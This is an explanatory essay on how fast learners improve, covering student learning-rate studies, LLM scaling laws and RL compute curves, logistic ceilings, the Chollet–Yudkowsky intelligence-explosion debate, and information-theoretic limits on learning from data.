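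Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* that the original result depended heavily on a few long sequences of attempts. In one college course, 16% of the sequences supplied 80% of the observations. They refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and first reproduced the original results. Then they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, in the 20 datasets where this was useful. The spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20, by a median of 118%.

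A likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. Students also practise for different lengths of time. Many tutoring programs move a student on once she has mastered a skill, while a student who is stuck may keep trying without improving. Lee and colleagues do not try to separate these explanations.

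Rough arithmetic with their medians puts one standard deviation of the learning rate at a little over a quarter of the average in the full data and about two-fifths in the shortened data. This makes the "astonishing" similarity look doubtful. But the compounding argument depends on the faster learners being the ones who knew more at the start, which the new analysis doesn't show.

The bend itself matters for the growth exponent r, the power relating learning speed to the stock of knowledge. For example, *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, reports that pupils practising a pitch got it right 65.6% of the time on the first attempt, 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Accuracy therefore rose about twice as much over the first four repetitions as over the next 25, and some of the later gain may have come from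 weaker pupils dropping out. Measured by accuracy, learning slows as skill grows, which corresponds to an r below zero.

### When an early lead widens

Reading is the standard example of the opposite pattern. A child who reads easily tends to read more, meets more new words, and finds the next book easier still. The psychologist Keith Stanovich described this in 1986 as a Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have will receive more. Simonsmeier and colleagues note that this effect could turn small early differences into large ones and help entrench social inequalities. They also describe a compensation effect, in which those who start behind catch up.

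Their own result for written teaching fits the reading account, although they know of no theory that predicted it. The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) discusses a 2021 paper by Witherby and Carpenter on a "rich-get-richer effect", in which prior knowledge of a subject predicts how much more people learn about it. A student who knows football may therefore learn more from a match report without learning chemistry any faster.

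Matthew effects in reading can occur even when children learn at similar rates per attempt. Suppose two children each learn one new word for every thousand words they read. If one reads 5,000 words a day and the other reads 1,000, the first learns five new words a day and the second learns one, even though their sample efficiency is equal. If reading better makes the first child read more, her learning speed will keep rising while she learns no more per page than the other child.

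Knowing more can also speed up learning by increasing how much experience a learner seeks or can handle, at least until the learner runs out of time in the day. Studies that measure progress per attempt don't capture this effect.

### Scaling laws

Machines make it easier to control how much experience a learner gets. A large language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Researchers have found that its error falls in a regular way as they add data, and usually describe the relation with a power law, also called a scaling law:

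error = a × D^(−α)

In the power law error = aD^(−α), D is the amount of data, a is a constant, and α measures how quickly error falls. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% after a million examples and α is 0.30. It takes about 10 million examples to reach 4%, 100 million to reach 2%, and a billion to reach 1%, so each halving of the error takes about ten times as much data. Error falls with computing power under a similar law, with its own exponent.

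A scaling law gives r for a single training run. If data arrive at a constant rate and knowledge is measured as 1 divided by the error, knowledge grows in proportion to t^α, where t is time. In the growth equation this means

r = 1 − 1/α

which is about −2.3 when α is 0.30. The more the model knows, the more slowly it improves.

1/error is arguably an arbitrary measure of knowledge, but r stays below 1 for any power of it. Squaring 1/error or raising it to the tenth power makes knowledge appear to grow faster, and can make r positive. But any power of t^0.30 is still a power of t, which grows more slowly than an exponential. Even an exponential of 1/error would grow more slowly than an exponential in time when α is 0.30. Reaching an r of 1 or more would take a measure as contrived as an exponential of the fourth power of 1/error.

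A model's learning can slow down without the model becoming a worse learner. Common grammar appears in every document, while an obscure fact may appear in one out of millions, so a model that has learned the common patterns has to read much more to find something new. The courier has the same problem in her last month, when most of her trips are on streets she already knows.

### Learning from a few examples

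The best evidence that knowing more makes machines learn faster is in-context learning, in which a pre-trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change. For example, a model shown four invented words with their plurals will often form the plural of a fifth correctly. An untrained network of the same size would produce gibberish from the same prompt. Earlier training has therefore raised the model's sample efficiency on the new task from almost nothing to close to a person's.

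In-context learning is a case of transfer, in which training on one task helps with another. Developers rely on transfer whenever they adapt an existing model to medical or legal work instead of training a new one. Transfer shows that prior knowledge can make learning much faster, although classroom averages don't show this.

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account the experience a learner brings to a task, which is a reason for caution about how much of this is new learning. A model that forms a plural after four examples has already been trained on billions of words, and may have practised nearly the same task. If so, the examples mainly affect which of its existing skills it uses. Similarly, telling an experienced courier that house numbers follow the same rule as in her last city doesn't teach her the idea of a numbering rule.

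What a model learns from a prompt doesn't change its weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. When it is lost, knowing more still makes learning faster, but the knowledge doesn't accumulate, and compounding requires both. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training without losing earlier knowledge. A system that did this well could use what it learned one day to learn faster the next.

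### S-shaped curves in reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance grows with computing power. (One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips used for AI.)

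Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and recorded the share of correct answers. To this pass rate they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues found this curve more stable than a power law for pass rates, which can't exceed 100%.

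The curve separates two kinds of improvement that are easy to confuse. The table compares three hypothetical training recipes that all start at a pass rate of 20%, with B equal to 1.

| GPU-hours | Basic recipe (ceiling 60%, midpoint 2,000) | Faster recipe (ceiling 60%, midpoint 1,000) | Higher ceiling (ceiling 70%, midpoint 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 40% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 47% | 45% |
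| 4,000 | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 59% | 67% |

After 2,000 GPU-hours the faster recipe looks best, but it has little room left to improve. Khatri and colleagues saw this in practice, where some methods that did well with little compute did worse than others when given much more.

Their own recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61%, higher than those of the established recipes they compared it with. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed it closely, which is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data already collected.

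Several changes moved the ceiling. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. Doing the final step of that calculation at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, the largest reported gain. A different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights) also raised it substantially, and batch size and model size affected it.

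Other changes, including the order of the problems and how the training scaled its rewards, mostly altered how fast the model approached its ceiling. A method that left the chips idle less reached nearly the same ceiling with less computing power.

Model size affected speed as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later revised to cover this work, reports that a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. The more capable model seems to have learned faster, but the two models differed in size as well as in what they had learned, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

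The S-shape comes partly from plotting computing power on a logarithmic axis, where each step is a doubling. When B is 1, the same curve on an ordinary axis has no slow start, and each GPU-hour brings less improvement than the one before. A run that uses chips at a constant rate would therefore improve more and more slowly from its first day.

Whether a ceiling is visible also depends on how long training lasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only late in training, with more computing power than most runs use. It compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the pass rate. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly (average R² above 0.99). Predictions up to twice the computing power were reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning.

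Most runs therefore can't show whether a ceiling is close, but they show diminishing returns, since under the simpler law each equal gain takes twice as much computing power as the last. That law can't hold forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

### From one run to the next

These measurements put r below 1 within a single training run, and probably for a person practising a single skill. The main exception is transfer, where knowledge from one task can make another much quicker to learn. But nobody has shown that transfer keeps raising a learner's speed in proportion to how much the learner knows.

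In all the training runs, however, the recipe and the model's basic design stayed fixed while the model learned. Good's argument is about machines that change the design. For example, the model in the 52% run could have trained for far longer without passing its ceiling, but people who understood the training software found the numerical fault, and every later run could start with the correction.

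The chemistry students learned at much the same rate whatever their preparation, but they used software that gave hints and feedback, and its designers improved it between the two semesters. Better knowledge of how people learn can also raise the rate for a whole class, even if a student's own knowledge of chemistry doesn't.

A series of flattening curves can therefore produce any shape overall. Efficiency grows exponentially across generations if each finished system helps its builders make the next run 1.5 times as efficient, but only linearly if each system adds a fixed amount. The curves from the individual runs could look alike in both cases.

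Across generations, r depends on how much each system contributes to designing its successor and on how quickly improvements like the numerical correction become harder to find. A learning curve from one run doesn't measure either of these.

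## The S-shaped model and its ceiling

The growth equation dK/dt = cK^r puts no ceiling on knowledge, K. Even if r is far below zero, as it was within single training runs, knowledge eventually passes any level, though it may take extremely long. A model in which growth levels off needs an extra term. The best-known such model is the logistic equation, which Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s and 1840s to describe how populations grow when resources are limited.

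### Adding a brake

The equation starts from exponential growth, dK/dt = cK, and subtracts a braking term that is tiny at first but grows with the square of K:

dK/dt = cK − cK²/M = cK(1 − K/M)

M is the ceiling. Suppose c is 1 per year and M is 1,000. A learner with 10 units of knowledge gains 10 units a year from compounding and loses 0.1 to the brake. At 500 units, compounding adds 500 a year and the brake removes 250. At 900 units, compounding adds 900 and the brake removes 810, which leaves a net gain of 90. At 1,000 units, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

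The courier example shows how this slowdown could arise. Her landmarks raise her learning speed in proportion to K, but once she knows 900 of the city's 1,000 streets, nine trips in ten teach her nothing new. The factor 1 − K/M is the share of streets she has yet to learn.

If K starts at K₀, the solution is

K = M / (1 + (M/K₀ − 1)e^(−ct))

The inflection point comes when K reaches half of M, after ln(M/K₀ − 1)/c years. With K₀ = 1 and c = 1 per year, that is 6.9 years for a ceiling of 1,000 and 13.8 years for a ceiling of 1,000,000.

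| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling 1,000,000 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 148 | 148 | 129 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 1,095 | 523 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 21,552 | 957 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 546,000 | 999 |
| 20 | 485 million | 998,000 | 1,000 |

A ceiling a thousand times higher only doubles the time to reach the midpoint, because exponential growth covers the extra distance quickly. Growth also flattens quickly, with the learner going from 10% to 90% of M in 4.4 years under either ceiling. Doubling c halves all these times but does not change M.

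An S-curve can also begin with growth that is faster than exponential. Forethought suggests putting a similar brake on such growth. For example, if dK/dt = K²(1 − K/M) and M is 1,000, a learner that starts at 1 unit has only 10 after almost 11 months, but 990 less than six weeks later.

### What the ceiling stands for

For a population, M is the number of animals a habitat can support. For knowledge, M could be everything there is to know about a subject, like all the streets in the city. It could also be the most that a particular learner can find out and remember, which may be much less.

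Forethought lists some ceilings that apply to any intelligence and others that apply to particular kinds of AI system. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict a chaotic system far ahead, and within our solar system it would have only one star to power it. An AI system might stall well before reaching those limits because of its training data, its chips or the neural-network method. A better method could raise some of these ceilings, so a plateau in one kind of system doesn't prove that intelligence has reached its limit.

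Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, bases his ceiling on a finite number of discoveries. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that gave the most total impact within that limit. Over 100 trials, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that science gets exponentially harder, which would explain why progress has been, in his judgement, only linear while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

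The pool runs out, so the model has a ceiling. But Chollet's figures fit a square-root law, in which quadrupling the total effort doubles the total impact, much more closely than an exponential decline. The square-root law would give the second researcher 332 points and the third 255, close to Chollet's 246. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, and the third would contribute only 120. Under the square-root law, exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate of the effort, until the pool ran low.

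Chollet then applies the exponential decline to an AI that improves itself. Each discovery helps it make the next one sooner but is worth a fixed fraction less than the last, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a limit. He says growth might look exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. The limit follows from the assumption that the fraction is fixed, which his simulation doesn't support. He admits that he had no data and tells readers to treat the model as something they read on a random blog.

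### Slowing down without stopping

Knowledge can show diminishing returns and still grow without a ceiling, as it does under two of the growth laws that Forethought compares. It grows like the square root of time if dK/dt = 1/K, and like the logarithm of time if dK/dt = e^(−K).

Growth without a ceiling can be extremely slow. Under the 1/K law, a learner that starts at 1 reaches 4.6 after ten years and 14 after a century, and it needs about 500,000 years to reach 1,000. The logistic learner can never exceed its ceiling of 1,000, but it reaches 999 in under 14 years, so for any practical purpose it is better off.

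The two kinds of slowdown respond differently to extra effort. If research effort, and with it c, grows exponentially, knowledge grows exponentially at half the rate under the 1/K law and linearly under the e^(−K) law. The logistic learner just reaches the same ceiling sooner. So if exponentially growing effort really has produced linear progress in science, steeply diminishing returns are enough to explain it, and that progress is not evidence that a ceiling is near.

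### Limits on speed

Some limits restrict how fast knowledge can grow but not how much. Forethought distinguishes a cap on the level of knowledge, which flattens the curve, from a cap on the slope, which makes growth linear, and a cap on the percentage growth rate, which makes growth exponential.

The hyperbolic learner with r = 1.5 and c = 1 is a good test case because, without a cap, its knowledge becomes infinite in year 2. In year 1 it has 4 units of knowledge and is gaining 8 a year, or 2 per unit. The table shows what happens if one of these three figures is capped at its year 1 value.

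| Year | No cap | Level capped at 4 | Slope capped at 8 a year | Growth rate capped at 2 per unit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | no finite value | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 | – | 4 | 20 | 218 |
| 5 | – | 4 | 36 | 11,924 |

A real cap would probably bend the curve gradually, but the long-run shapes would be the same. All three caps keep knowledge from becoming infinite in a finite time, but by year 5 one learner has about 3,000 times as much knowledge as another.

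Forethought thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to cap the speed of improvement. A generation, or one turn of the improvement loop, might take decades if it involves a new way of printing chips, months if it involves a better method of pre-training, or seconds if an AI only rewrites the software around a model. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements early.

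Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the generation time starts at 16 months and halves with each generation until it reaches a floor of one month. Growth is faster than exponential for the first five doublings, which take 31 months. After that, growth is exponential, but capability still doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 every year.

Growth might therefore change shape several times during an intelligence explosion. Forethought describes exponential growth at the pace of human research, then faster-than-exponential growth as AI shortens the loop, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. Someone who fitted a curve to only one of these periods could describe that period correctly and still be wrong about the next.

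### Every exponential ends somewhere

The usual argument for an S-curve is that nothing real grows exponentially forever. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, says that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a phone had one. An invasive species spreads until it fills the available territory. The essay adds that no process in Earth's history can have spiralled completely out of control, because the planet still exists in its current form.

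The history of the Earth is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to record a runaway process that had destroyed the planet. It also rules out only the most extreme outcomes. The rise of human intelligence didn't destroy the planet, but it left chimpanzees far behind.

Even if the argument is right that a ceiling exists, it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Suppose human ability corresponds to 100 units in the logistic example. The learner with a ceiling of a million units passes that level after 4.6 years, and the one with a ceiling of 1,000 passes it less than six weeks later. Both follow S-curves, but the first levels off at 10,000 times human ability and the second at ten times, which would give people very different reasons to worry.

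Analysts could predict the ceiling for smartphones by counting potential customers, but nobody can make a similar count for intelligence. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* nevertheless predicted that generative AI would flatten "well short of superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence) unless developers added abilities such as memory and iterative exploration. The plateau had not arrived by GPT-5, whose estimated time horizon was many times as long as GPT-4's. There may still be a ceiling, but this illustrates how hard it is to guess where it is.

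Yudkowsky uses the name "bounded, therefore harmless" for the fallacy of assuming that anything with a limit is safe. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he accepts that the speed of light and the supply of atoms would eventually stop any growth in intelligence. But he points out that a supernova's heat is also finite, and a fireproof suit still wouldn't help anyone survive it.

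### Chollet's case against an explosion

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the 2017 essay Yudkowsky was replying to, Chollet gives a reason to expect a low ceiling. He argues that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and their culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing, a language of perhaps 5,000 words and few problems to practise on. Chollet compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else. He also argues that people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional control over their circumstances, as they would if brains were what mattered most.

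Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would rule out human achievements. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. Human brains are all close variations on one design, so we can't infer from the differences between people what a brain a hundred times larger could do.

The example of the gifted ancestor shows that culture can raise the ceiling for the same kind of brain, and the example of the chimpanzee shows that a better brain can too. Neither shows how much a mind beyond the human level would gain from today's surroundings.

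Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it played far better than any human, without studying any recorded human games. This is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can reproduce perfectly, so the program had a complete environment and as many games as it could play. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the wider problems that people solve. Chollet could answer that a laboratory or a marketplace is much harder to simulate than Go.

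Chollet also argues that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Better manufacturing robots make better robots, and a larger empire can afford a larger army. But then something else becomes the bottleneck, or a rival fights back, so he says such systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement". His main example is science, where every discovery gives later researchers new tools, but he judges that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous 50 years. In the podcast clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that a system can speed up its own problem-solving but disputes that an explosion follows.

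MIRI's reply counters that world economic output has grown exponentially, even though every necessary input had to keep pace or be replaced. That is a fair answer to Chollet's general claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but it doesn't settle the case of science, where Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so calling its progress linear is a judgement rather than a measurement.

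Chollet and Yudkowsky both accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about much of what those bottlenecks are and how much they slow progress. Chollet thinks that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that their work might go only 50 times faster. The bottlenecks would then remove 95% of the speed-up, but the researchers would still do 50 years' work in a year.

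### One S-curve after another

A field can keep growing after one method reaches its ceiling if another method takes over. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the futurist Kurzweil (2001) argues that each method follows its own S-curve, but technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially because inventors switch to a new method as the old one levels off.

His main evidence is computing, which went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the 20th century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he adds that the pressure to find a new method rises as the limits of the old one become clear. For example, transistors took over when engineers could no longer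 shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum.

A new method raises M, the ceiling in the logistic equation. If new methods keep M at ten times current knowledge, K, the factor 1 − K/M stays at 0.9, and growth remains exponential at 90% of its full rate. Growth can therefore stay exponential as long as the ceiling rises in proportion to knowledge.

Kurzweil extrapolates the steady arrival of new methods from history; his equations don't explain it. In his model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, which is the growth equation with r = 1 and no limiting term. He gets faster-than-exponential growth by adding spending that rises exponentially on its own. Even he expects the limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries.

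Computing is also a favourable example because new methods kept arriving. Kurzweil concedes that transport is at the top of an S-curve. He explains that communication technology now meets many of the needs that used to require travel. That may be true, but one could make a similar excuse for almost any technology that stalls.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen proposed a "complexity brake", the opposite of accelerating returns. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarises his case that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, partly because it needs new software as well as faster hardware. In a passage on the brake, *Existential risk from AI* argues that deeper understanding requires ever more specialised knowledge, and that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects a similar brake on current AI development,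 with more repetition and waste as companies add computing power and AI agents.

Chollet objects that new methods come from a finite pool too, so each should matter less than the last. A series of S-curves can also grow more slowly than an exponential if new methods take longer and longer to arrive, even if they never run out and each is as big an advance as the one before. If each method raises the ceiling tenfold and one arrives every ten years, capability doubles about every three years indefinitely. If the first wait is ten years and each later wait is twice as long as the last, capability grows only like time to the power 3.3, which is slower than exponential.

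## How observation and data limit learning

New methods can't overcome a limit that comes from missing observations. Thinking cannot create information about a fact if nothing the learner has observed bears on it. However fast the courier thinks, she can't work out at her kitchen table whether the city closed a bridge this morning. She has to see the bridge, hear from someone who did, or notice something that depends on it, such as heavy traffic on her own street. She could still work out the shortest route past 30 addresses she already knows without leaving the table, even if nobody has ever taken that route.

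### The data processing inequality

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, turns this claim into a theorem. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Let X be an unknown fact, Y everything the learner has observed, and Z any conclusion the learner draws from Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

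I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about what the data describes. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of eight depots, so that finding it takes three bits of information. If the courier reads in a note that the depot is north of the river, where four of the eight are, she gains one bit. However long she studies the note, her best guess will still be right only one time in four.

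Y has to include what the learner knew beforehand. For a language model, that includes all the text it trained on. If the courier knows that this sender only uses depots near a railway station, she may be able to go straight to the parcel after reading the note, while a stranger would still have four depots to search. Two learners can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same observation without breaking the rule.

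A learner that receives b bits a day can gain at most b bits of information about the outside world each day, so that information grows linearly at best. Indefinite exponential growth would require exponentially more observation. But a learner may be far below this limit, because an ordinary camera delivers millions of bits a second, most of which repeat what earlier ones showed.

### What computation can add

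The inequality ignores the computation that thinking requires. The prime factors of 3,127 are 53 and 59. In Shannon's sense, anyone who knows the number already has all the information about its factors, but finding them still takes work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theory misses this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Mathematicians likewise derive theorems from axioms without observing anything new. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess from only the rules and a learning method, both simple to describe.

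Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They tested it on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the patterns were periodic, and the model quickly learned the little structure they had. Under rule 30 the output was effectively random for the model, which learned no structure from it. Under rule 54 the model improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. The three programs are almost identical and take the same computing power to run, so the same amount of computation can produce data with a lot of learnable structure or almost none.

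Knowing a system's rules may also do little to help a learner predict it. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that often the only way to find out what a set of rules leads to is to apply them step by step. A learner in this position needs more computing power, and further observations of the rules won't help.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how observation and computation both limit learning. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid h of the starting cells from the model and asked it to predict the result. More computing power reduced the model's remaining uncertainty to h bits, exactly the information they had withheld, but no lower. The computing power needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as if the model were trying all 2^h possible starting rows.

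### How far a few observations can go

A small number of observations can be enough if each one is informative. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses can single out one from 2^20, or 1,048,576. Forty can single out one from about a trillion. Less informative answers take much longer:

| Share of remaining hypotheses each answer rules out | Answers needed to get from 1,048,576 to one |
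|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 49 |
| 10% | 132 |
| 1% | 1,380 |

Unreliable answers also raise the number needed. If one answer in ten is wrong, each carries only about 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from 20 to about 38.

The number of hypotheses can grow just as quickly, though. If a city has 1,000 bridges and each is open or closed independently, there are 2^1,000 possibilities, and twenty answers establish the state of only twenty bridges. But if there are a million plausible rules for how the city numbers its houses, twenty yes-or-no answers that each rule out half the remaining rules are enough to find the right one, which then applies to every street. A few observations are therefore more useful for finding a short rule than for learning a long list of unrelated facts.

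### "That Alien Message" and "thinkism"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a fast thinker could learn from little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale, stars begin to brighten and dim in sequence, sending one bit a second. After about seven weeks people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which form a picture. They have ten years to study it before the next picture arrives.

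By then their two leading theories are that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. The second picture fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected. The humans in the story stand for an AI that thinks so fast that years pass for it between one video frame and the next.

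According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in absolute terms. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can extract from sensory data, but he thinks it is far above anything science has achieved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The blogger titotal criticized this claim. Three frames give three heights, and any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, far less than a pixel.

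The frames therefore can't show that Einstein was right and Newton wrong. But Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would think of general relativity as a hypothesis, which takes computation rather than data. In his own story, too, ten years of thought leave two theories that only a second picture can decide between.

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking about it. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he writes. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but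 people would have to test the simulation against real cells at the real cells' pace. Kelly still expects a superhuman AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would.

The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version, adds that imagination and persistence matter as well as intelligence, since some researchers succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. This is a weaker point against machines than missing data, because machines could repeat an experiment more patiently than any person but would still be held back by the data they lacked.

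Yudkowsky's and Kelly's views are both consistent with the data processing inequality. They disagree about whether existing observations contain the answers to the important questions. Yudkowsky assumes that these observations contain a great deal that people have failed to extract, while Kelly assumes that most of the data needed for problems such as ageing don't exist yet.

Data probably limits learning more in some subjects than in others. The basic laws of physics are short, so a modest number of good observations might identify them. A cell is the product of billions of years of evolutionary accidents, and many facts about it are like the state of the 1,000 bridges. Protein folding is somewhere in between. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, can predict the shapes of most proteins far faster than laboratories can measure them, but it learned to do so from more than 100,000 structures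 that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

Kelly also assumes that experiments can't go much faster. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) replies that the speed of an experiment depends partly on the experimenter. For example, a cleverer researcher might find a tiny experiment that gives the same information without waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. He says companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of affordable talent and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time.

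That is a good reason to think experiments could go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show how much faster. It also wouldn't be much of a coincidence if scientists and experiments both limited the pace of research, because laboratories can choose between hiring another scientist and buying a faster instrument, and sensible ones spend money on both. Loosemore grants that some crucial experiments may be impossible to speed up, and that nobody can fully tell in advance which ones.

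### Forecasting chaotic systems

Even when better observations are available, they sometimes bring little benefit. The weather is a chaotic system, which means that, as in the earlier forecasting example, small errors keep doubling until they swamp the forecast. If the error starts at e₀, doubles every τ days and makes the forecast useless once it reaches E, the forecast works for

T = τ log₂(E/e₀)

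days. T is the prediction horizon, which has nothing to do with METR's time horizon. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days and people can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees.

| Starting error (degrees) | Doublings before the limit | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 days |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 17 days |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 30 days |
| 0.0000001 | 25 | 50 days |

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because the error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. The next thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Once a computer can finish the forecast in time, a faster one doesn't help, because the error is already in the starting measurements.

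This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prediction. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system may still learn its statistics. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on 3 March two years from now, but good weather records show how often it rains in March. A forecaster who takes new measurements every morning can also start each forecast with a small error, which is often more useful than predicting 50 days ahead.

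### Human text and synthetic data

Today's language models get most of their knowledge of the world from text that people have written, and the supply of good text is finite. In the scaling law discussed earlier, each halving of the error took about ten times as much data. If a developer has already used a tenth of the suitable text, the rest is enough for one more halving. If the supply then grows by 5% a year, the halving after that would take 47 years with the same training method.

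A method that extracts twice as much from each page would double what a learner can get from the existing text. Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies in which a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back. They also cite one that points the other way, since it attributes most progress in algorithms to methods that learn more from the same data. Such methods can bring a learner closer to the limit set by the data processing inequality, but not past it.

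Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models or programs generate. As the inequality suggests, such data is often useless for learning facts about the outside world. If a model trained on nothing about a village writes a thousand articles about it, a second model trained on those articles learns only the first one's guesses. But a small model can learn a lot from a larger model's outputs, because the larger one was trained on data that the small one wasn't. A computer can also create useful training data by working out answers that follow from known rules. For this kind of data, Finzi and colleagues advise against transformations that a computer can easily undo, because those add little.

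### Tasks a machine can check

Mathematics and programming are especially suitable for AI-generated training data, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can produce large numbers of mathematics problems, keep those whose solutions pass a check, and use them to train later models.

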